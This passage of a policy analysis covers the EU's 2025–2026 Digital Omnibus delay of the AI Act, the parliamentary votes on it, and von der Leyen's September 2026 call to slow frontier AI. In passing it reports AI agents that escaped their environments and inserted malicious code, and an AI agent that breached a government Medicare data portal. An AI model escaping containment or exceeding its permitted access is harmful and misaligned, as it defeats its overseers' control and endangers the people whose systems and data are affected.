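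Within two weeks, EDRi, a network of more than sixty digital rights groups, used the Copenhagen remark in its response to the Commission's consultation on the omnibus. It wrote that von der Leyen had "confirmed" that simplification was "as feared, a political push for 'deregulation'" (EDRi, 2025). This was a fair reading of what she had said about the programme as a whole, though she had not said it about the AI Act.

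EDRi also argued that nobody could yet know whether the Act worked, because much of it did not yet apply. It said any change would therefore rest on guesswork and would punish companies that had spent money preparing for the original dates. The lack of evidence is a strong argument against rewriting untried duties, but a weaker one against delaying them, because the standards were clearly missing. EDRi answered that the Commission should have provided guidance, resources and timely standards instead of reopening the law.

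On 9 July 2025, 43 associations, including EDRi and BEUC, wrote to Virkkunen and two other commissioners asking them not to delay or reopen the Act. They said simplification "should not be used to drive deregulation", particularly without credible evidence that it was needed, as Stieffatre reported in *EDRi, BEUC and over 40 associations urge European Commission not to simplify*.

Criticism had grown sharper by November. Shortly before the Commission published its proposals, 127 civil society groups and trade unions signed a letter reproduced in ARTICLE 19's *EU*. They called the omnibus a covert attempt to dismantle protections and feared "the biggest rollback of digital fundamental rights in EU history". Their most specific complaint about AI concerned registration. They warned that companies could decide their own systems were exempt without the public or the authorities knowing.

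On the day of the proposal, campaigners sent four mobile billboards around Brussels calling on von der Leyen to stand up to Donald Trump and Big Tech, according to The Brussels Times' *EU wants fewer cookies but some warn of 'biggest attack'* (2025). They accused her of giving in to pressure. Neither they nor the 127 organisations mentioned extinction or her 2023 speech, or questioned whether she still believed what she had said about AI that year.

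The Commission continued to call its proposal simplification. Cyprus Mail quoted an official as saying at a briefing that "simplification is not deregulation" and that it meant taking "a critical look at our regulatory landscape". Parts of the omnibus do simplify the rules. Bodies that test AI systems, for example, can now apply for approval once instead of several times. But postponing a rule does not simplify it, and dropping the duty to train staff, which accounted for most of the savings the Commission claimed, would have been deregulation in the ordinary sense.

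### From planned rejection to a large majority

In November 2025 the bill looked likely to split von der Leyen's majority in Parliament. S&D, the Greens and The Left planned to reject the Commission's proposals, which S&D said "would recklessly undermine the EU's digital legal framework". The Greens said the Commission seemed to be caving in to Trump and Big Tech. Renew had "major concerns" but liked some of the measures for businesses. Only the EPP welcomed the package outright. Agence Europe thought the EPP might pass it with the far right.

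Breton, by then a former commissioner, joined the critics. "No one is fooled over the transatlantic origin of these attempts," he said.

MEPs raised the same suspicion at a hearing of the civil liberties committee on 26 January 2026. McNamara, by then one of the two rapporteurs for the bill, said many of the changes mirrored requests from American technology companies. He asked whether EU law would now stand only until "powerful lobby groups" or foreign states questioned its benefit to them. Juan Fernando López Aguilar, a Spanish member of S&D, wanted to see a record of the Commission's reasons for reviewing laws that did not yet fully apply. Renate Nikolay, a senior Commission official, answered that the Commission had listened to European businesses and acted on Draghi's report, according to Andrews, in *European Parliament LIBE hearing tackles Digital Omnibus skepticism*.

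Almost every group criticized the draft, Ermert wrote in *Digital "Omnibus"*. Even the EPP's Voss doubted whether it would bring legal clarity, and he urged his colleagues not to rush because of the AI Act's timetable.

It was reasonable to suspect American companies, but their influence explains only part of the bill. They lobbied for changes and got a delay, but they did not get a higher threshold for systemic risk, which mattered most to the firms that train the largest models. European governments and manufacturers also wanted the delay, and the civil liberties group Liberties traced the change for machinery to a direct demand from German industry.

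In IAPP's *Navigate 2025* (2025), McNamara called a delay "acceptable" but warned about its dangers. He and his co-rapporteur, Arba Kokalari of the EPP, steered the bill towards a compromise that restored much of what the Commission had wanted to remove. The two committees in charge approved their report in March 2026 by 101 votes to 9.

After the deal with the Council in May, EDRi, Amnesty International, ECNL and six other organisations called on Parliament and the Council to reject it. EDRi's *AI Omnibus deal* (2026) argued that reopening a law before it applies gives powerful companies "a second chance to weaken rules they dislike". That objection applies however mild the final text is. EDRi also objected to moving machinery out of the Act's main regime, because machinery law deals with physical safety, while a machine with AI may also monitor workers or set their pace.

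ECNL signed the same call but judged the result more kindly, writing in its own analysis that "many of the worst suggested changes did not prevail". Companies must still register systems they have exempted, although they no longer have to publish their reasons or the countries where people use them. Public bodies and some others must still assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before using it, a requirement that some in industry had wanted to end.

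Parliament adopted the deal on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* gives the figures by group.

| Group | Position in November 2025 | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPP | In favour | 167 | 0 | 1 |
| S&D | Planned to reject | 114 | 4 | 11 |
| Renew | Divided | 57 | 0 | 11 |
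| Greens | Planned to reject | 35 | 2 | 9 |
| The Left | Planned to reject | 8 | 31 | 2 |
| Patriots | | 20 | 6 | 51 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR) | | 13 | 0 | 62 |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations | | 0 | 0 | 22 |
| Non-attached | | 9 | 14 | 5 |

S&D and the Greens had come to support the deal, and the alliance between the EPP and the far right never formed. Of the 174 abstentions, 135 came from the three groups to the right of the EPP. Pisonero Hernández reported in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* that the ECR abstained because it thought the text did too little to simplify the rules and support AI development. The Patriots also thought it did not go far enough and had tried to have the deal rejected. The abstentions are therefore poor evidence of concern about safety or rights.

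The Greens voted for the bill despite their objections. In the debate the day before, they and The Left said that the EU had "yielded to blackmail" and had not needed to reopen the Act, but they welcomed the ban on sexual images. French MEPs were unusually reluctant, even though their government had campaigned for a delay. Only 7 of the 73 who took part voted in favour, and *AI Omnibus* (Szczepanski, 2026) notes that the French members of Renew and the Socialists largely abstained.

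The Council approved the changes on 29 June. Some who wanted lighter rules were no happier than EDRi. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argued that the Act asks too much of high-risk systems and that the changes were "more cosmetic than real". In her view, they only gave Brussels more time. Because the deadlines are now fixed, companies will face the original problem again in December 2027 if the standards are still missing.

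## The September 2026 call to slow frontier AI

In her yearly State of the Union address to the European Parliament on 16 September 2026, von der Leyen backed a slowdown of the most capable AI, seven weeks after the delay of the AI Act took effect. As recently as late August, she had urged European businesses to make great strides in AI to make up for the continent's loss of economic power, according to The National's *Don't be a spectator* (2026).

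### The address

Von der Leyen called herself an optimist about AI "if we get it right", but said the world would never unlock AI's possibilities without addressing the risks. She warned that AI could enable hacking "on a level we never thought possible" and that models able to improve themselves posed a growing danger. *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) reports that she also cited recent incidents in which AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped their environments and inserted malicious code.

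She then told MEPs that the CEOs of the most advanced companies were saying that "it is time to slow down on the self-recursive models". "Self-recursive" is not a standard term, and she seems to have meant models that help to build their own successors. She added, "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too."

Von der Leyen's main proposal was a meeting with the leading laboratories. The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026), an official summary of the address, says that the Commission will invite them to discuss European support for "ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier". This wording suggests that the companies would slow development themselves with help from public authorities, but the summary does not specify what help.

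Von der Leyen also promised to work with Canada, the United Kingdom and other partners on model evaluation, verification, early warning and AI security. She greeted Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, at the start of her *State of the Union 2026 Address* (von der Leyen, 2026), and offered Canada a technology alliance as part of a plan to make it the EU's first associate member.

Von der Leyen called the AI Act "a crucial piece to putting guardrails in place". In 2023 she had also presented the Act as the guardrails, but had proposed nothing to slow the development of frontier models. In September 2026 she supported a slowdown and left its size and timing to be discussed with the companies.

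Von der Leyen also promoted AI in the same passage. She said that "we do not need to be the ones who develop the frontier technology" to get the most value from it. She saw Europe's strengths in using AI in factories, hospitals, farming and self-driving vehicles, and promised initiatives in November for these and other industries, including defence and space. The Danish newspaper B.T. reported in *EU vil sætte tempoet ned og skabe sikker og mere klimavenlig AI* (B.T., 2026) that AI threatened security and jobs but that Europe should still take part and create value from it. A Reuters report in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, *المفوضية الأوروبية تؤيد إبطاء تطوير الذكاء الاصطناعي وتدعو مختبرات لمحادثات حول المخاطر* (2026), led with the slowdown and the invitation to the labs.

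### Amodei's essay

Dario Amodei of Anthropic had coined "pace the frontier" four days earlier, in an essay of 12 September. Stanciuc (2026), in *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union*, explains that Amodei urged competing laboratories to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. Amodei also wanted them to let third parties work inside each laboratory and carry out evaluations, and to ask Washington for an antitrust exemption.

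Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, so laboratories that coordinated a slowdown could end up in court. The Commission, which enforces competition law in the EU, could have offered them concrete help, such as guidance on which agreements it would tolerate, but its summary of the address contains no such offer.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported Amodei the same day. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not, and on 15 September, the day before von der Leyen spoke, he argued on X that competition already gives laboratories an incentive to build safely. AI developers were therefore less united than her word "clear" suggested, unless she did not count Meta among the most advanced companies.

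American officials and some technology executives objected that slowing down could give China an advantage. The planned meeting would do little to answer this objection. Soares and Jahangir describe the guests as leading American labs, and people who fear losing to China are worried about American companies promising to slow down.

Scientists including Shrishak and Birhane had criticized von der Leyen in November 2025 for relying on technology executives, and in September 2026 she again cited CEOs.

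Her case was better this time, however. A CEO who says the next model will be astonishing is helping to sell it, but a slowdown may cost the company money, so a CEO's request for one carries somewhat more weight. The difference is not large, because a slowdown that every competitor joins also protects whichever company is ahead. The incidents she mentioned were stronger evidence than either kind of statement, since investigators can check what an agent did and how it got out. An official who wanted to avoid the old complaint could have relied on those incidents alone.

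### Researchers and campaigners

Risto Uuk, head of European policy and research at the Future of Life Institute, was the most favourable of the people who spoke to Soares and Jahangir. He found von der Leyen "unusually direct" about the risks from advanced models, including their ability to hack and to improve themselves. The institute had previously been unhappy with European leaders and had urged countries not to sign the declaration of the 2025 Paris summit.

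But Uuk thought that Brussels still lacked "clear red lines" and independent evaluation of the strongest models. Uuk also thought it had no convincing answer to the harder question of what Europe will do if nobody can show that humans remain in meaningful control of a system. A red line here is a capability or kind of behaviour at which a developer has to stop. Without red lines, there is no fixed standard for judging pace, and each laboratory can say that it is already going slowly enough.

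The complaint about evaluation is also fair. The AI Act requires developers to test their own most capable models. Von der Leyen's plan to cooperate on evaluation with Canada and the UK might one day lead to outside tests, but she did not announce that developers would have to submit to them. Amodei asked laboratories to take in third-party evaluators, and his essay was more specific on this point than the Commission's summary.

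Cori Crider, executive director of the Future of Tech Institute, disliked "hearing Amodei's 'pace the frontier' rhetoric being copied almost wholesale". Crider also complained that Europe knows it needs its own infrastructure but acts as if it must advance through Big Tech. This suspicion resembles Daniela Tafani's 2023 charge of regulatory capture, and there was more to support it in 2026 because von der Leyen took over an executive's slogan within four days and the Commission put it in its list of initiatives. Still, borrowing a phrase does not show that the idea is bad. If Amodei was right about the danger, a regulator ought to agree, and in the quoted remarks, Crider does not say whether frontier models should slow down.

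Nicole Lemke, who researches AI policy at the think tank interface, read the invitation to the labs as a sign that Europe wanted a role in governing frontier risks, but worried about whether it could keep one. Lemke argued that frontier know-how builds on itself, so that those who have it keep gaining in what their models can do, in skilled people and in knowing how to test AI. In Lemke's view, Europe needs enough technical depth in models and hardware to sustain its advantages in applied AI, but does not have to win the race to build the largest models.

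Von der Leyen wanted Europe to help evaluate frontier models but also said that Europe could do without developing them. If people learn to judge such models largely by building them, not developing them would make Europe less able to evaluate them. Britain's AI Security Institute is some evidence that a government can test frontier models without training its own, but the institute depends on hiring people who know how the laboratories work.

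Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that tracks lobbying in Brussels, found it ironic that von der Leyen was stressing the importance of guardrails when the Commission "has teamed up with the tech industry to deregulate the digital rulebook". Vranken was referring to lobbying over the Digital Omnibus.

The rest of the address gives Vranken some support. Von der Leyen said earlier in the speech that her 12 omnibus proposals were reducing administrative burdens by around €17 billion a year. She wanted to "slash" the burden on business further and asked national governments for a pact against gold-plating, the habit of adding national requirements to EU rules. She therefore argued for both cutting rules and keeping guardrails in the same speech. The charge is weaker for frontier models, because the omnibus left their developers' core duties in place and gave the AI Office more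 power.

Soares and Jahangir saw a different change of position. They called von der Leyen's remark about not needing to develop frontier technology "a major shift" from her 2025 address, which described European AI as essential to Europe's future independence. They did not compare the remark with her 2023 extinction warning.

### The powers the Commission already had

Stanciuc noted in The Next Web that von der Leyen was adopting the language of a slowdown while leading a regulator that already has enforcement powers over the same models. This point is more awkward for her than Crider's complaint about vocabulary, because a regulator with such powers does not normally begin by asking how it can support a company's efforts.

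Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand a developer's documents, evaluate a general-purpose model itself and fine the company. If a model poses a serious enough risk, the Commission can restrict it or order the developer to withdraw it from the EU market.

But they are less useful for slowing development. The Act applies to American companies because they offer their models in Europe. A laboratory in California that used a model internally to build a better one, and offered neither in Europe, would be largely outside the Commission's authority. Von der Leyen was worried about this kind of self-improvement. To slow it, she needed either the laboratories' consent or American law, so a meeting was a reasonable place to start.

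The same defence does not cover everything Uuk wanted. Without anyone's consent, the Commission can evaluate a model on sale in Europe or explain what evidence of human control it would accept. Von der Leyen could have announced either step.

### Members of the European Parliament

MEPs gave the call to slow frontier AI a mixed response, according to Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026). Sceptics noted that most of the leading developers are outside Europe. This objection is about whether the EU can slow frontier AI, so someone who thought a slowdown urgent could share it. It is also an argument for von der Leyen's promise of closer safety cooperation with other countries, which Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026) reported alongside her call to slow down.

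Brando Benifei, the former co-rapporteur who has called loss of control a real threat, seemed likely to welcome the address, but it is unclear whether he responded.

His group, the S&D, set out its position in *S&Ds on AI governance* on 22 October, after a plenary debate on the global governance of AI. Group vice-president Alex Agius Saliba rejected self-regulation and said that Europe could not rely on the goodwill of "Big Tech oligarchs". "Let's stop reacting to Big Tech's agenda," he said. The statement does not mention von der Leyen or her invitation to the labs, but it is hard to reconcile with a policy of supporting "industry efforts".

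The Socialists and Democrats wanted the EU to convene a global forum with the United States, China and other technological powers, whereas von der Leyen had spoken of "like-minded partners". A forum limited to such partners would be easier to arrange, since Canada and Britain already want to cooperate. One that included China would do more to address the American objection to slowing down, if China made any commitments.

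The group also opposed any attempt to reopen the AI Act or the GDPR and asked the Commission to bring back the AI Liability Directive, though these demands had less to do with frontier models.

To show the danger, the group cited an OpenAI agent that breached the Australian government's Medicare data portal in June, and a cyberattack on hundreds of French supermarkets in October. The first example is much stronger, because the group did not say in its statement that AI had any part in the second.

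The group also recalled that in 2026 it had "opposed deregulation disguised as simplification" in the Digital Omnibus. It had opposed the Commission's draft, but most of its members then voted for the compromise that became law, so the group had weaker grounds than Vranken to complain about the result.

### Whether Europe should build frontier models

The remark that Europe need not develop frontier technology caused a separate argument, mostly among companies. Politico covered the argument on 22 October, and the Chinese news site Guancha relayed the report in *冯德莱恩想放弃追赶中美，欧盟企业不干了* (观察者网, 2026).

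Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French model developer Mistral, had argued in a widely shared article that Europe had to choose between building and surrendering. He warned that Europe would lose its remaining standing in the world if it gave up on frontier AI. In an interview that week, he added that if Europe only built applications on foreign models, it would get the leftovers and a serious trade imbalance.

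Jarek Kutylowski, who runs the German translation company DeepL, made the economic argument more precisely. Companies now spend on AI models some of the money they used to spend on software engineers. Engineers' salaries stay mostly in Europe, but subscription fees for American models do not, so Europe loses part of the value even when its companies use AI well.

Max Junestrand, the head of the Swedish legal AI company Legora, sided with von der Leyen. He thought that trying to set up a competitive frontier laboratory now was very unrealistic, and that governments and companies should use their resources to get value from the technology instead of struggling to catch up.

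Each of these executives recommended a policy that suited his own company. Mistral and DeepL develop models and would benefit from European support for that work. Legora sells a service to lawyers and needs good models, whoever makes them. Kutylowski's point about where the money goes is still a sound reply to von der Leyen's claim that Europe could get the most value from AI without developing frontier models, because Europe might pay much of that value to American suppliers.

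Some of the criticism overstated von der Leyen's position. She said that Europe did not need to lead at the frontier to benefit from AI, which Guancha presented as a wish to stop chasing the United States and China. But in late July the Commission had launched a €30 billion plan for seven AI computing centres, or "gigafactories", and a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn was training a frontier model that would work in all the EU's official languages. In her address she listed the gigafactories among the areas where "we have already done a lot".

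Her remark does make that spending harder to explain. In 2025 she had promoted the gigafactories as places to train very large models, and if Europe can prosper without such models, it has less reason to pay for the gigafactories. The centres can also run models that others have trained, which would fit her emphasis on factories and hospitals, but that is not the purpose she first gave.

Giorgos Verdi of the Open Markets Institute Europe told Soares and Jahangir that the EU had begun to take digital sovereignty more seriously than ever but had not effectively reduced its dependence on others. Margarida Silva, a researcher at SOMO, a Dutch centre that studies multinational companies, considered the Cloud and AI Development Act the biggest development of the year. The act, which the Commission has proposed, aims to increase demand for cloud services under European control and triple the EU's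 computing capacity.

Renew, the liberal group in von der Leyen's majority, responded to the pessimists with a paper against "AI defeatism". The EU's AI envoy warned that Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up. Neither position rules out limiting the pace of frontier AI development. If the leading American laboratories slowed down, European developers would find it easier to catch up, although a limit that applied to everyone would eventually constrain them too.

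Von der Leyen had given no date for her meeting with the laboratories, and Stanciuc noted that she had not named the companies she would invite. In early December it was still unclear whether the meeting had taken place.
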